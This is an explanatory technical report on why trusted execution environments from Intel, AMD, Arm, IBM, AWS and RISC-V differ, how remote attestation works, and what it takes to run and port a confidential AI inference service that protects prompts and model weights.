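# Why trusted execution environments lack a common standard, and what that means for secure AI workloads

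## What is a trusted execution environment, and why do AI services use one?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer where the hardware shields a running program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM, Amazon Web Services (AWS), NVIDIA and the community around RISC-V, an open processor design, have each built their own version. A running instance of a protected program is called an enclave. The term began with one Intel product, and engineers now use it for every vendor's. An enclave that consists of a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, is called a confidential VM.

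TEEs protect data while a processor is using it. Disk encryption protects stored data, and TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, protects data as it crosses a network. Neither protects data during computation, because most computation needs unencrypted data in memory, and whoever controls the machine can normally read that memory.

The usual definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Under this definition, a TEE must provide "a level of assurance" of three properties. Data confidentiality means that unauthorized parties cannot view data while the TEE is using it. Data integrity means that they cannot add, remove or alter that data, and code integrity means that they cannot add, remove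 or alter the program's code. The two integrity properties matter as much as confidentiality because they let the data's owner trust the result of the computation.

Everything else is optional. Some TEEs also hide the program's code, some launch only authorized programs, and some run only a fixed set of functions. Remote attestation, the procedure by which an enclave proves to a distant party what code it runs and on what hardware, is also optional. The consortium does require attestation for "confidential computing", its name for protecting data in use with hardware-based TEEs, so a product can be a TEE without being enough for confidential computing. A service on the internet needs attestation because without it, a user cannot tell an enclave from an ordinary server whose operator calls it one.

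The consortium requires hardware because any layer of software is only as secure as the layers beneath it. An operating system can isolate one process from another, but anyone who controls the operating system can turn that isolation off. Moving the protection into the chip means the user no longer has to trust the operating system's vendor, the cloud provider or its administrators. The user must still trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

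It is less clear how much of the protection has to be hardware. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) takes up an earlier criticism that the consortium separates hardware-based TEEs from software ones without defining either, and leaves unclear whether firmware counts as hardware. This matters in practice because the TCB of AMD's confidential VMs includes firmware and processor microcode that AMD can update. Michaud and colleagues settle for a broader definition, in which a hardware-based TEE "relies on assistance from the hardware" to provide the three properties. This includes mostly-software designs that rely on the processor's memory protection. The broader definition is more useful for comparing products, but it gives a buyer even less idea of how strong each one is.

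### The attacker, and what the protection leaves out

Unlike conventional security, which trusts a machine's owner, confidential computing treats the owner as a possible attacker. It also distrusts the host's operating system, its administrators, other programs on the machine and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Michaud and colleagues assume an adversary who controls all software outside the enclave, including the bootloader and firmware. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should make an attack by the platform's operator no longer "economically or logically viable", but concedes that a state or a well-equipped laboratory may still find such an attack worthwhile.

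TEEs do not protect against denial of service, because an operator can always stop an enclave by stopping the machine. They also do not prevent a bug in the protected program from exposing its data. If a malformed request makes the program reveal its memory, the data leaks even though the hardware worked correctly.

It is harder to assign responsibility for side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its running time or power consumption, that can reveal secrets without an observer reading memory. The consortium gives a simplified example from elliptic curve cryptography, in which a program works through a secret number bit by bit. It performs a doubling for each 0, and a doubling and an addition for each 1. Somebody who measures the processor's power use can read the bits from the measurements, and somebody who can only time the whole run still learns the proportion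 of ones. The programmer has to fix this by adding a dummy addition for every 0, because the chip cannot. The consortium therefore divides responsibility between TEE vendors, third parties and application developers. Intel excludes side channels from the threat model of SGX, its older process-level TEE, and AMD excludes some important kinds for its confidential VMs.

The field also disagrees about physical attacks. The consortium counts basic ones as in scope, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips, listening on the memory bus or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes only long, invasive attacks such as scraping a chip open. Michaud and colleagues leave all hardware attacks out of their comparison. The consortium also acknowledges "grey areas", which are attacks that some vendors defend against and others do not. One example is rollback, in which a host feeds an enclave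 an old copy of the enclave's data. Two products can therefore both meet the definition of a TEE but stop different attackers.

### One private request, step by step

Suppose a user wants a chatbot to summarize a medical letter, and the chatbot runs in a confidential VM in a data center the user has never seen. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard terms for the remote attestation that follows. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols. It defines roles and messages and leaves the data formats to others.

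When the operator boots the confidential VM, each layer of software computes a cryptographic hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short number that in practice changes completely if anybody alters a single bit of the input. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the kernel, which could then hash an application. These hashes are the measurements. The system stores or signs each one so that the layer it describes cannot rewrite it, which prevents an altered bootloader from hiding the change.

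When the user's chat app connects, it sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The hardware combines the nonce with the measurements and signs them with a key that only the chip holds, producing a signed report called evidence. Because the signature covers the new nonce, an operator cannot replay evidence recorded earlier from an uncompromised machine.

Evidence must also belong to the machine the user is connected to. Otherwise a dishonest operator could run a genuine enclave on one server and present its evidence from another, unprotected server. Services prevent this with attested TLS, which ties the keys of the encrypted connection to the evidence, so that only the enclave described in the evidence can read what the user sends.

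A verifier then checks the evidence's signature using an endorsement, typically a certificate in which the chip's manufacturer certifies that the signing key is inside genuine hardware. Next, it compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that an approved release of the software should produce. These checks depend on the root of trust, a component that nothing else measures and that the verifier accepts on the manufacturer's word.

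The relying party is whoever acts on the verdict, in this case the chat app. It trusts nothing by default, so it waits for a good verdict before encrypting the medical letter for the enclave and sending it.

The verifier and the relying party can be the same program. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which the user's device checks the evidence itself and compares the measurements with a log that an outside company keeps. When the verifier is a separate service, Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In the "background-check model", the app forwards the evidence, unread, to a verifier it trusts. In the "passport model", the enclave gets a signed result from the verifier in advance and shows it to each client.

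A successful attestation check shows that an approved build was running on genuine hardware at about the time of the request, but not that the build is harmless. If the approved release copies every prompt to an outside disk, the check will still pass, because the approved release is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concludes that users still have to trust the model's owner unless they can audit what the program does with their data.

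### What AI services want from an enclave

A computer running a language model needs full access to the prompt, the answer and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. These often belong to different parties. A hospital may own the prompt and an AI company the weights, while a cloud provider owns the computer that processes both. *Security Model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere, states that without confidential computing, the cloud provider can read anything in the host computer's memory.

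The most visible reason for using a TEE is to keep prompts secret, which has become a selling point. In September, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a Cohere service meant to keep business customers' data out of reach of both Cohere and the cloud provider. In late November, OpenAI began testing a comparable feature, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Such features appeal more than a privacy policy because they give customers something they can check. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, argued that such mechanisms give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but listed software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unsolved problems.

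AI companies also want to protect the weights, which are expensive to produce and, for the most capable models, dangerous if stolen. The procedure is the same as for the medical letter, with the model's owner as a second relying party. The weights are stored on disk encrypted. As Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explains, a key server releases the decryption key only if the enclave's evidence passes its check. The model provider checks the enclave before releasing the key, and the user checks it before sending data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this combination mutual attestation. The research organization RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be dangerous enough to interest state-backed attackers, in a report on securing model weights that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite.

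The key server must stop accepting an enclave release once a flaw is found in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start an old release with a known flaw. If the key server still accepts that release's measurements, the enclave passes attestation and receives the key, and the attacker can then exploit the flaw to read the weights.

Attestation can also prove which software and model produced an answer. A boot measurement covers the model only if the weights are hashed too, which *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes. The enclave hashes the weights, attaches a nonce and signs both, and a verifier, who may be a regulator, compares the hash with that of the expected model. Hashing a large model for every question would be too slow, so the enclave does it once at startup and reuses the result. Microsoft's Azure cloud already publishes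 an attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) builds on that approach for public funding decisions, where an applicant might reasonably ask whether the agency used the model it had announced.

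Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, so it needs no trusted chip, but it is slow. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, announced a system that runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on encrypted data at two tokens (word fragments) per second, more than twenty times faster than the best academic prototypes. For a model of the same size inside TEEs, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of encrypting traffic between the processor and graphics chip at under 7%, and at close to nothing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Homomorphic encryption by itself also doesn't ensure that the server performed the right computation.

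In exchange for that speed, users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the rest of the TCB. Meta acknowledges that its TEE-based service uses different technology from end-to-end encryption and needs different security guarantees. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further and argues that TEEs have not resolved the conflict between secure messaging and AI.

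### Four things that would have to match

To move the chatbot to another vendor's TEE without users having to do anything, the operator would need the two platforms to have four things in common. Platforms can share one of these and still differ in the other three.

The first is the program's interface, meaning the form a program must take to run in a TEE and the functions it may call. Some TEEs protect a single process inside an ordinary operating system. For these, the programmer usually has to adapt the code with the vendor's toolkit and decide which data to keep inside the TEE. Others protect a whole virtual machine and can run existing software with little or no change.

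Platforms can launch and measure the same unchanged program in different ways. Developers package a software container into Amazon's image format for an AWS enclave, while for Google's Confidential Space they build a container and sign its measurements. AMD's processor hashes the memory pages that hold the virtual machine's image, together with data about those pages. Other systems use a trusted platform module, a dedicated security component, to record each stage of the boot process. The same source code therefore produces different hashes, and a client that has the reference value for only one platform will reject the program on another.

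Birkholz and colleagues observe that the format of the evidence is often specific to a device and vendor, whereas the verifier's result can be vendor-neutral. With a good verifier, the chat app therefore doesn't have to handle these differences, but somebody still has to write and maintain a check for every platform. The shared vocabulary also has gaps. In *SoK*, a poster on attestation in confidential computing, Sardar, Fossati and Frost point out that the RATS architecture leaves out local attestation, in which one enclave proves itself to another on the same machine, and so cannot express Intel's mechanisms.

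The last is what the guarantee covers, meaning which attackers the platform stops once every check has passed. Birkholz and colleagues note that results from different kinds of hardware differ in strength, sometimes by a lot. When Anthropic published its design, the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI accelerators were not yet well established, so the company planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. A verifier could approve both that design and one that shuts the hypervisor out, even though a compromised hypervisor could expose the user's letter in Anthropic's design.

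## How do the vendors' designs differ?

TEE designs differ mainly in how they protect a program's memory from the operating system and hypervisor, and in how much other software the user then has to trust. On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides which memory each program may use. It does this with page tables, which translate the program's addresses into locations on the memory chips, usually one 4-kilobyte page at a time. When the computer runs virtual machines, the hypervisor keeps a second set of page tables for them. Whoever controls these tables can read a program's memory or swap its pages while it runs.

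The designs also differ in whether they protect part of a process or a whole virtual machine (VM). Process designs take more programming work but keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small because it excludes the operating system. A confidential VM's TCB includes the VM's entire operating system. Michaud and colleagues think process designs are more secure, but find that the cloud industry has largely chosen VMs because they are easier to use.

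### Protecting part of a process

Intel released Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015, in its sixth-generation Core processors. The programmer divides an application into a trusted part, called an enclave, and an untrusted part. The enclave is stored in the Enclave Page Cache, a reserved region of memory that the processor encrypts. Execution can enter the enclave only through channels the programmer has defined. The processor allows access to an enclave's pages only while it is running that enclave's code, and blocks the operating system, the hypervisor and all other programs. The untrusted part handles files and network connections, which the enclave cannot reach by itself.

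The processor does this checking, so SGX needs no separate monitoring software. Red Hat's *Current Trusted Execution Environment landscape* (2019) lists the TCB as the processor and one component of one process. It also notes that the protection is one-way. The operating system cannot look into the enclave, but the hardware does not similarly protect the operating system from the enclave, so malware could hide there. A virtual machine's boundary, by contrast, protects both sides.

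In the first version of SGX, all the enclaves on a machine shared about 128 megabytes of protected memory, and an enclave could not add memory after it started. An 8-billion-parameter language model needs about sixty times that much, even at one byte per parameter. *Move fast, make shit*, an essay by a Google engineer who works on confidential computing, describes how the engineer's team tried to make SGX usable and ended up writing Asylo, which was close to an operating system. Asylo had to simulate every system call and treat every answer from the host as suspect, and Google later froze its development. According to the essay, SGX failed because of its vulnerabilities, small memory and difficult programming model. Intel's second version let enclaves add memory while running, but Intel then dropped SGX from its personal computer chips and kept it only in its Xeon server processors.

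Keystone, an open-source research design from 2019, protects the same kind of unit on RISC-V processors but uses software to set the boundary. A small program called the security monitor runs at the processor's highest privilege level. It uses Physical Memory Protection, a standard RISC-V feature in which a few registers each specify a region of memory and the access allowed to it. The monitor gives each enclave a region and sets the registers so that the operating system cannot access it. The processor enforces these rules on every memory access.

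Anyone can inspect or change Keystone's monitor, and it runs on many ordinary RISC-V chips. However, each enclave occupies one register and the monitor needs two, so a chip with 16 such registers can run only 14 enclaves at once. Penglai, another open-source RISC-V design, removes this limit with two hardware extensions of its own, so it does not run on standard chips.

### AMD checks the hypervisor's page tables

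The main technical difference among designs that protect whole virtual machines is what manages the page tables. Matsushita and Kourai's *Software-defined SEV for Confidential VMs Based on the Delegation Architecture in RISC-V* contrasts two approaches. Intel, Arm and RISC-V use a trusted monitor, while AMD leaves the job to the untrusted hypervisor and has the processor check the results.

AMD's current design is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). The AMD security processor, a small controller on the same chip as the main processor, manages a separate random encryption key for each confidential VM. It has its own memory and runs firmware signed by AMD. As *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains, encryption engines in the memory controllers encrypt the VM's private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. A hypervisor that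 reads a private page therefore gets only ciphertext.

Encryption does not stop the hypervisor from replacing an encrypted page with an older copy, or from altering the page tables so that the VM finds the wrong page at a given address. AMD guards against both with the reverse map table, which records which VM owns each 4-kilobyte page and at what address that VM should see it. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory needs about 4 gigabytes of entries.

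To give a VM a page, the hypervisor runs an instruction that fills in the page's entry and marks the page as not yet validated. The hypervisor can then no longer write to the page. The VM runs its own instruction to accept the page and mark it as validated. Whenever the processor later translates one of the VM's addresses, it compares the result with the page's entry and blocks the access if they disagree. If the hypervisor points the same address at a different page, that page's entry will not match. If the hypervisor rewrites that entry too, the page loses its validated mark, and the processor still blocks the access.

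AMD reached this design in stages. The original SEV encrypted only memory, and a second version, SEV-ES, also encrypted the processor's registers. SEV-SNP, in server chips that began shipping in early 2021, added protection against remapped and replayed pages. "AMD SEV" on a product page can therefore mean three different levels of protection. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that the extra checks slowed a standard processor benchmark by only about 4% and server-side Java by 2%.

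Matsushita and Kourai argue that AMD's approach can shrink the software TCB because it needs no monitor to manage page tables. The reduction is smaller than it looks because customers must still trust the updatable AMD firmware on the security processor. The VM also contains virtual firmware, the code that starts its operating system. Each large cloud provider supplies its own, according to the Google engineer's essay, so two customers with identical AMD chips in different clouds trust different code.

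### Intel, Arm and IBM add a trusted monitor

Intel introduced Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. The main processor, rather than a separate security processor, runs the TDX module, a program that Intel signs. It runs the module in an extra mode, from a reserved region of memory that the hypervisor cannot access.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of Intel TDX fit together. When the machine starts, MCHECK verifies its configuration. One loader then verifies and starts a second, which verifies and installs the TDX module. To create a confidential VM, the hypervisor selects a key number and calls the module, which programs a secret key into the memory encryption hardware under that number. The hypervisor still supplies memory and decides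 when the VM runs, but only the module can edit the page tables for the VM's private memory. TDX relies on an enclave from SGX, Intel's older design, to sign evidence.

The monitor adds a lot of code to the TCB. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, Intel added 34,862 lines to the module for features such as moving a running VM to another server. About 8,000 of them define metadata, processor settings and the tables needed for such moves. The review, which Google carried out with Intel's help, found a flaw that let a hypervisor take over a confidential VM completely and four others that leaked the module's own memory. Intel has fixed all five. Intel gave the reviewers the module's source code but not MCHECK's, which is closed and undocumented, so the review could not cover the whole TCB.

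Arm announced its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in 2021 as part of Armv9, a new version of its processor architecture. A confidential VM runs in a "realm". The processor keeps the hypervisor out of realm memory by checking memory accesses against a granule protection table, which records whether each block of physical memory belongs to the realms, the ordinary system or another protected area. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) creates the realms and keeps them apart from one another by managing their page tables. The hypervisor has to call the RMM to add memory to a realm or run it. Arm specifies what the RMM must do, and different groups can write their own versions, such as Islet, which is open source and written in Rust.

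With IBM's Secure Execution for mainframes, the customer encrypts the VM's kernel and boot files before they reach the data center, so that only chosen machines can decrypt them. At launch, the hypervisor passes the encrypted image to the ultravisor, which is trusted firmware running beneath the hypervisor. The ultravisor checks the image, decrypts it and starts it in memory that the hypervisor cannot access. If the hypervisor needs to move a page to disk, the ultravisor encrypts the page first and checks its integrity when it returns.

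IBM has argued that this makes remote attestation unnecessary, because if the encrypted image contains a secret that only the customer knows, a successful login already shows that the right image is running on an approved machine. According to Red Hat's comparison of confidential computing platforms, IBM nevertheless added remote attestation and hardware memory encryption with its z16 mainframe. On the older z15, the ultravisor keeps the host out, but the data in the memory chips is unencrypted. IBM also built a similar system for its Power processors, the Protected Execution Facility, whose ultravisor is open source.

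### RISC-V writes the design in public

The RISC-V Confidential VM Extension (CoVE) is an openly written specification that any chip maker can implement. In its main form, it divides the trusted software into a root manager and a TEE security manager. The root manager runs at the highest privilege level and splits the machine into isolated domains (Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025, *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains*). The ordinary operating system and hypervisor run in one domain, and the confidential VMs run in another under the TEE security manager.

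To give memory to a confidential VM, the hypervisor calls the security manager. The root manager then moves permission for those pages from the hypervisor to the confidential domain by updating each domain's memory protection table. The security manager then adds the pages to the VM's own page tables. The processor checks every access against the table of the domain it is running and blocks forbidden accesses with an error that goes to the root manager. The hypervisor still schedules the VMs.

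Products that follow the open CoVE specification can still differ. Matsushita and Kourai describe two other arrangements that it allows. In one, the hypervisor runs inside a virtual machine under the security manager, so the chip needs no memory protection table. In the other, the security manager runs at the highest privilege level and uses the same protection registers as Keystone. CoVE also leaves memory encryption to each platform, so someone with access to the memory chips might be able to read their contents on one compliant platform but not on another.

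CoVE is also unfinished. The supervisor domain specification, which defines the memory protection table, was due for ratification in the third quarter of 2025. According to the *RISC-V Tech Journal*, RISC-V International's architecture committee was still reviewing it that November and asked for a ratification plan. The *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library*, which has entries up to June 2026, lists neither this specification nor CoVE. In July 2026, Pathak (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/5] Add Smsdid and Smmpt supervisor domain protection*, gave the latest version as 0.49 when submitting support for it to OpenSBI, the standard open-source RISC-V firmware. Pathak tested that code on an emulator.

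Hardware is beginning to appear. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Alibaba announced a processor core whose feature list includes the supervisor domain extension. The core is a design for other companies to build into their chips, not a finished chip. *CoVE in Action* (Cui and He, 2026), the abstract of a talk for a Linux conference in October, promises a demonstration of CoVE's main arrangement "running end-to-end on real RISC-V hardware". That would be a clear advance on late 2025, when Michaud and colleagues found no hardware for some of the extensions CoVE needs. However, the abstract does not name the chip or give performance figures.

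AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are much easier to adopt. Ubuntu 26.04, a widely used version of Linux, supports both designs, on the host and in the confidential VM (Loutfi, 2026, *Ubuntu's virtualization hardware enablement (HWE) stack*). Arm's CCA falls in between. The program for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Computing MC* (2026) lists CCA support in KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, as still under development.

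### TrustZone and Nitro Enclaves

Arm TrustZone, from 2004, is older than all of these and does not fit either group. It divides a device into a normal world, which runs an operating system such as Android, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system. The hardware prevents the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. Phone makers use the secure world for sensitive functions, as Samsung does in its Knox security system. But there is only one secure world, so customers who distrust each other cannot each have their own. Ordinary developers also usually can't load programs into it, which is why Red Hat's 2019 survey did not count TrustZone as a full TEE.

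With AWS Nitro Enclaves, introduced in 2020, customers set aside some of the processor cores and memory of a virtual machine they already rent. Amazon's Nitro hypervisor uses these to create a separate virtual machine, the enclave, which the original machine cannot inspect. The enclave has no persistent storage, no outside network connection and no way to log in. It communicates only through a local channel to the original machine.

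Nitro Enclaves run on Intel, AMD and Amazon's Arm-based processors, so they span more processor makers than any other commercial design described here, but they are available only in Amazon's cloud. Users must also trust Amazon's hypervisor, which enforces the isolation and therefore belongs to the TCB, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX exclude the hypervisor. AWS says that the Nitro System also enforces isolation at the memory controller, but Michaud and colleagues found it unclear what the dedicated hardware contributes.

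| Design | Year | Unit of protection | Trusted monitor | Memory encryption and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | 2004 | One secure world per device | Secure operating system | Hardware access control; no built-in encryption |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | Part of a process | None; the processor does the checks | Encryption and integrity protection in the original design |
| Keystone | 2019 | Part of a process | Open-source security monitor | Access rules; no encryption in the basic design |
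| AWS Nitro Enclaves | 2020 | Virtual machine split from a rented one | Amazon's Nitro hypervisor | Isolation by the hypervisor and, according to AWS, the memory controller |
| IBM Secure Execution | 2020 | Virtual machine | Ultravisor firmware | Host access blocked; hardware encryption since the z16; integrity checks on pages returning from disk |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 2021 | Virtual machine | Security processor, with checks in the main processor | One key per VM; integrity through the reverse map table |
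| Arm CCA | 2021 (announced) | Virtual machine | Realm Management Monitor | Encryption; access control through the granule protection table |
| RISC-V CoVE | 2022 (first draft) | Virtual machine | TEE security manager and root manager | Access control through the memory protection table; encryption left to the platform |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | Virtual machine | Intel-signed TDX module | One key per VM; integrity protection |

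### Why the designs diverged

The vendors' designs differ partly because their processors use different instruction sets, the basic commands a processor can execute. Arm, IBM and RISC-V each had to build on their own privilege levels and memory controls. But AMD and Intel processors share the x86 instruction set, and their designs still differ. AMD built its protection around a separate security processor, while Intel extended its existing virtualization and memory encryption features and reused SGX for signing.

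Software can reproduce one processor family's design on another, but performance suffers. Matsushita and Kourai rebuilt AMD's page-table checks on an emulated RISC-V machine, using a trusted firmware module and one small hardware extension. Their version detected the remapping attacks that AMD's reverse map table is meant to stop. But a confidential VM took 5.5 times as long to boot as an ordinary one, and its performance fell by 5% to 90%, depending on the workload. Emulators are a poor guide to exact speeds, but these results suggest why manufacturers put such checks into hardware.

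The designers also had different customers in mind. TrustZone suited phones, where the manufacturer chooses the few programs that need protection. SGX first appeared in personal computers, and its small protected memory was enough for passwords and keys. AMD designed SEV for cloud customers who wanted to move existing software without rewriting it. Large AI models, which came later, fit much more easily into a confidential VM than into the original SGX.

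Red Hat's 2019 survey found no industry agreement on how to build a TEE and no standards for programming or attestation, so software written for one platform tied its users to that platform. By then, SGX had been on sale for four years, and moving away from it meant rewriting applications. Because most processors are proprietary, outsiders could not add a common interface to the hardware or easily study the existing designs. Michaud and colleagues note that researchers often have to reverse engineer the chips to learn how their security features work.

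The Google engineer's essay adds a commercial motive, which is that businesses fear standardizing will make it easier for customers to swap their platform for a rival's. The engineer considers this fear misplaced for something as minor as how a virtual machine starts, where companies gain little from being different. That is one insider's opinion, but it is consistent with every large cloud provider maintaining its own virtual firmware.

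The newer designs resemble each other more. TDX, CCA and CoVE all give a trusted monitor control of the page tables, and engineers from Intel, IBM, Qualcomm and Alibaba contributed to the RISC-V white paper. The designs still use different instructions and calls to the monitor. Agreement has come more easily in the Linux kernel, which has to support all of them. Its maintainers held up security fixes for confidential VMs for months because nobody had agreed on which attacks Linux should resist, until an engineer from Intel and another from AMD wrote a shared threat model.

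## What must a programmer change to move between designs?

A programmer moving a program from Intel SGX to a confidential VM mostly deletes code, but has to put some of it back to move the program on to AWS Nitro Enclaves. The programmer also has to find out where each platform gets its keys, time and random numbers, and which inputs it measures.

One example is a small service that answers customers' prompts with a language model small enough to fit in SGX's protected memory. The model's weights are stored encrypted on disk, and the service holds the key and decrypts them when it starts. The machine's operator should never see the key, the decrypted weights or the prompts.

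### The SGX version has two halves

The programmer first uses Intel's development kit to split the service into the trusted and untrusted halves that SGX requires. *CCX* (Schulze, Holz and Freiling, 2026) describes how the halves communicate through calls into the enclave (ECALLs) and calls out of it (OCALLs). The programmer declares these calls in Intel's Enclave Definition Language, and a tool generates the code that passes their arguments between the halves.

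This service needs three ECALLs to install the key, load the weights and answer a prompt. It also needs OCALLs to read the weights file and get the time. The untrusted half passes encrypted network traffic to the enclave. The TLS connection has to end inside the enclave, or the untrusted half could read the prompts.

A program can work even if the programmer splits it badly between the enclave and untrusted code. If only the decryption routine runs in the enclave and it returns the decrypted weights to the untrusted half, the service answers prompts correctly, but the operator can copy the model. Michaud and colleagues warn that such a mistake with a vendor's kit can defeat the purpose of the TEE. According to *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* in the Linux kernel documentation, enclave code can also write to ordinary memory outside the enclave. A buffer placed there by mistake exposes its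 contents.

After compilation, Linux builds the enclave. The driver copies the code and data into protected pages, and the processor adds them to the measurement. A final instruction checks the developer's signature on that measurement.

When the enclave first starts, the model's owner checks its evidence and sends it the decryption key. To avoid repeating this after every restart, the enclave can seal the key by encrypting it with a second key, which the processor derives from its own secret and the enclave's identity. The untrusted half then stores the sealed copy on disk.

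The programmer chooses whether the enclave is identified by its measurement or by the developer's signing key. Using the measurement means that any change to the program produces a different sealing key, so a new release cannot open a file sealed by an earlier one. With the signing key, later releases by the same developer can open the file. In both cases, the file cannot be opened on another processor.

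The date comes from the host through an OCALL, so a dishonest operator can make an expired certificate look valid. Random numbers are safer because the processor's RDRAND instruction works inside the enclave.

### In a confidential VM, the split disappears

In a confidential VM, the service becomes a single ordinary program that opens its own files and connections, so the programmer deletes the declarations and the generated code. The old enclave cannot run unchanged inside a TDX VM, because SGX's instructions cause a fault there, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

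All of a TDX VM's memory starts out private, so the hypervisor cannot read it. But the hypervisor also provides the VM's virtual disk and network card, which need to exchange data with the VM. The VM's kernel therefore marks some pages as shared, and its drivers copy data through them. *AMD Memory Encryption*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the same restriction in AMD's design, where devices can transfer data only through shared memory.

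The service never has to mark a page itself, but everything it writes to the disk or network passes through memory that the host can read. Suppose a programmer left in a debugging line that logs every prompt. In the SGX version, that line needed an OCALL, which a reviewer could have spotted in the list of declarations. In the VM, it is an ordinary file write that puts readable prompts on the operator's disk unless the VM encrypts its disk. The port therefore needs disk encryption inside the VM and a new review of everything the program writes.

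#### The private and shared marks

Programmers who write kernels and drivers do have to mark pages as private or shared, and AMD and Intel use opposite conventions. Both use one bit in each page-table entry, but setting it makes a page private on AMD and shared on Intel. Lendacky (2021), in *Confidential Computing Platform Capability checks*, a source file in the Linux kernel, notes one exception, an AMD mode called vTOM that follows Intel's convention. Shutemov (2022), in *x86/coco*, added two functions that set the right value on either vendor's chips, so other kernel code does not depend on which convention applies.

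The difference still caused a bug in the kernel's handling of mprotect, a system call that changes a page's permissions. Shutemov (2024) fixed it in *x86/tdx*. When the kernel rewrote the page-table entry, it kept AMD's bit but lost Intel's, so the VM began treating shared pages as private. That can break communication with the host, but it does not expose secrets. Losing AMD's bit would have been worse, because it would have marked private pages as shared.

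#### Accepting memory

A confidential VM must also accept each new private page before using it, to defend against swapped pages. Version 2.9 of UEFI, the standard interface between firmware and operating systems, introduced a common concept of memory acceptance. But each platform has its own protocol for accepting memory, according to a kernel patch description archived by the Linux news site LWN.

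On TDX, the hypervisor adds a page in a pending state and the VM accepts it by calling the TDX module, as Intel (2026) specifies. On SEV-SNP, the VM requests that the hypervisor make the page private, then validates it with AMD's PVALIDATE instruction. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'x86_cc_for_v6.5'* put both procedures behind one function. Intel's branch tries to accept a gigabyte at a time, then 2 megabytes, then 4 kilobytes. AMD's branch uses only the two smaller sizes. On any other platform, the function stops with an error.

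AMD's SEV-SNP has four privilege levels inside the VM, and only software at the highest level can run PVALIDATE. If the operating system runs at a lower level, it has to call a separate service module to validate pages.

On standard Linux, none of this requires changes to the service. The firmware typically accepts about 512 megabytes before the kernel starts, and the kernel accepts the rest as programs need it. This shortens startup, but accepting memory is slow, so some of the delay moves to when the service loads the weights.

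#### Sealing keys

The new VM cannot open the file that the SGX enclave sealed, because it cannot derive the same key. The model's owner has to check the new platform's evidence and send the decryption key again. What happens at the next restart depends on the vendor.

SEV-SNP has a replacement for SGX's sealing key. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a call that returns a key the VM can use for sealing, derived from a root key. TDX 1.5 has no such call. *Loose SEAL*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, suggests that Intel may have left it out because sealing can allow replays of old data. The post lists two existing workarounds: keeping a key in a trusted platform module, or recovering the data from copies of the service on other machines.

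Cocoon, a network for running AI models in confidential VMs, gets a sealing key for TDX from an SGX enclave on the same machine. Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* gives the steps:

1. The VM creates a temporary key pair and obtains a TDX report that contains a hash of the public key. Only the processor that produced the report can verify it.
2. The SGX enclave verifies the report, which proves that the VM is running on the same processor.
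3. The enclave hashes its own sealing key together with the VM's measurements, the TDX firmware version and a name for the key's purpose. The result is the VM's persistent key.
4. The enclave encrypts this key for the VM and attaches its own evidence. The VM checks that evidence before using the key, because otherwise the host could substitute a fake enclave.

With this method, changing the VM's image or updating the TDX firmware changes the key, and if the processor fails, the key is gone for good. By contrast, the documentation for Islet's *Sealing Key Derivation*, which covers Arm CCA, describes a key that is tied by default to the developer's identity instead of the exact software version, so it can survive updates.

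Cocoon expects TDX 2.0 to provide sealing keys directly. Until then, the simplest portable choice for the example service is to fetch the decryption key from the model's owner after every restart, once its evidence has passed, instead of sealing the key. However, the service then cannot restart while the owner's key server is down.

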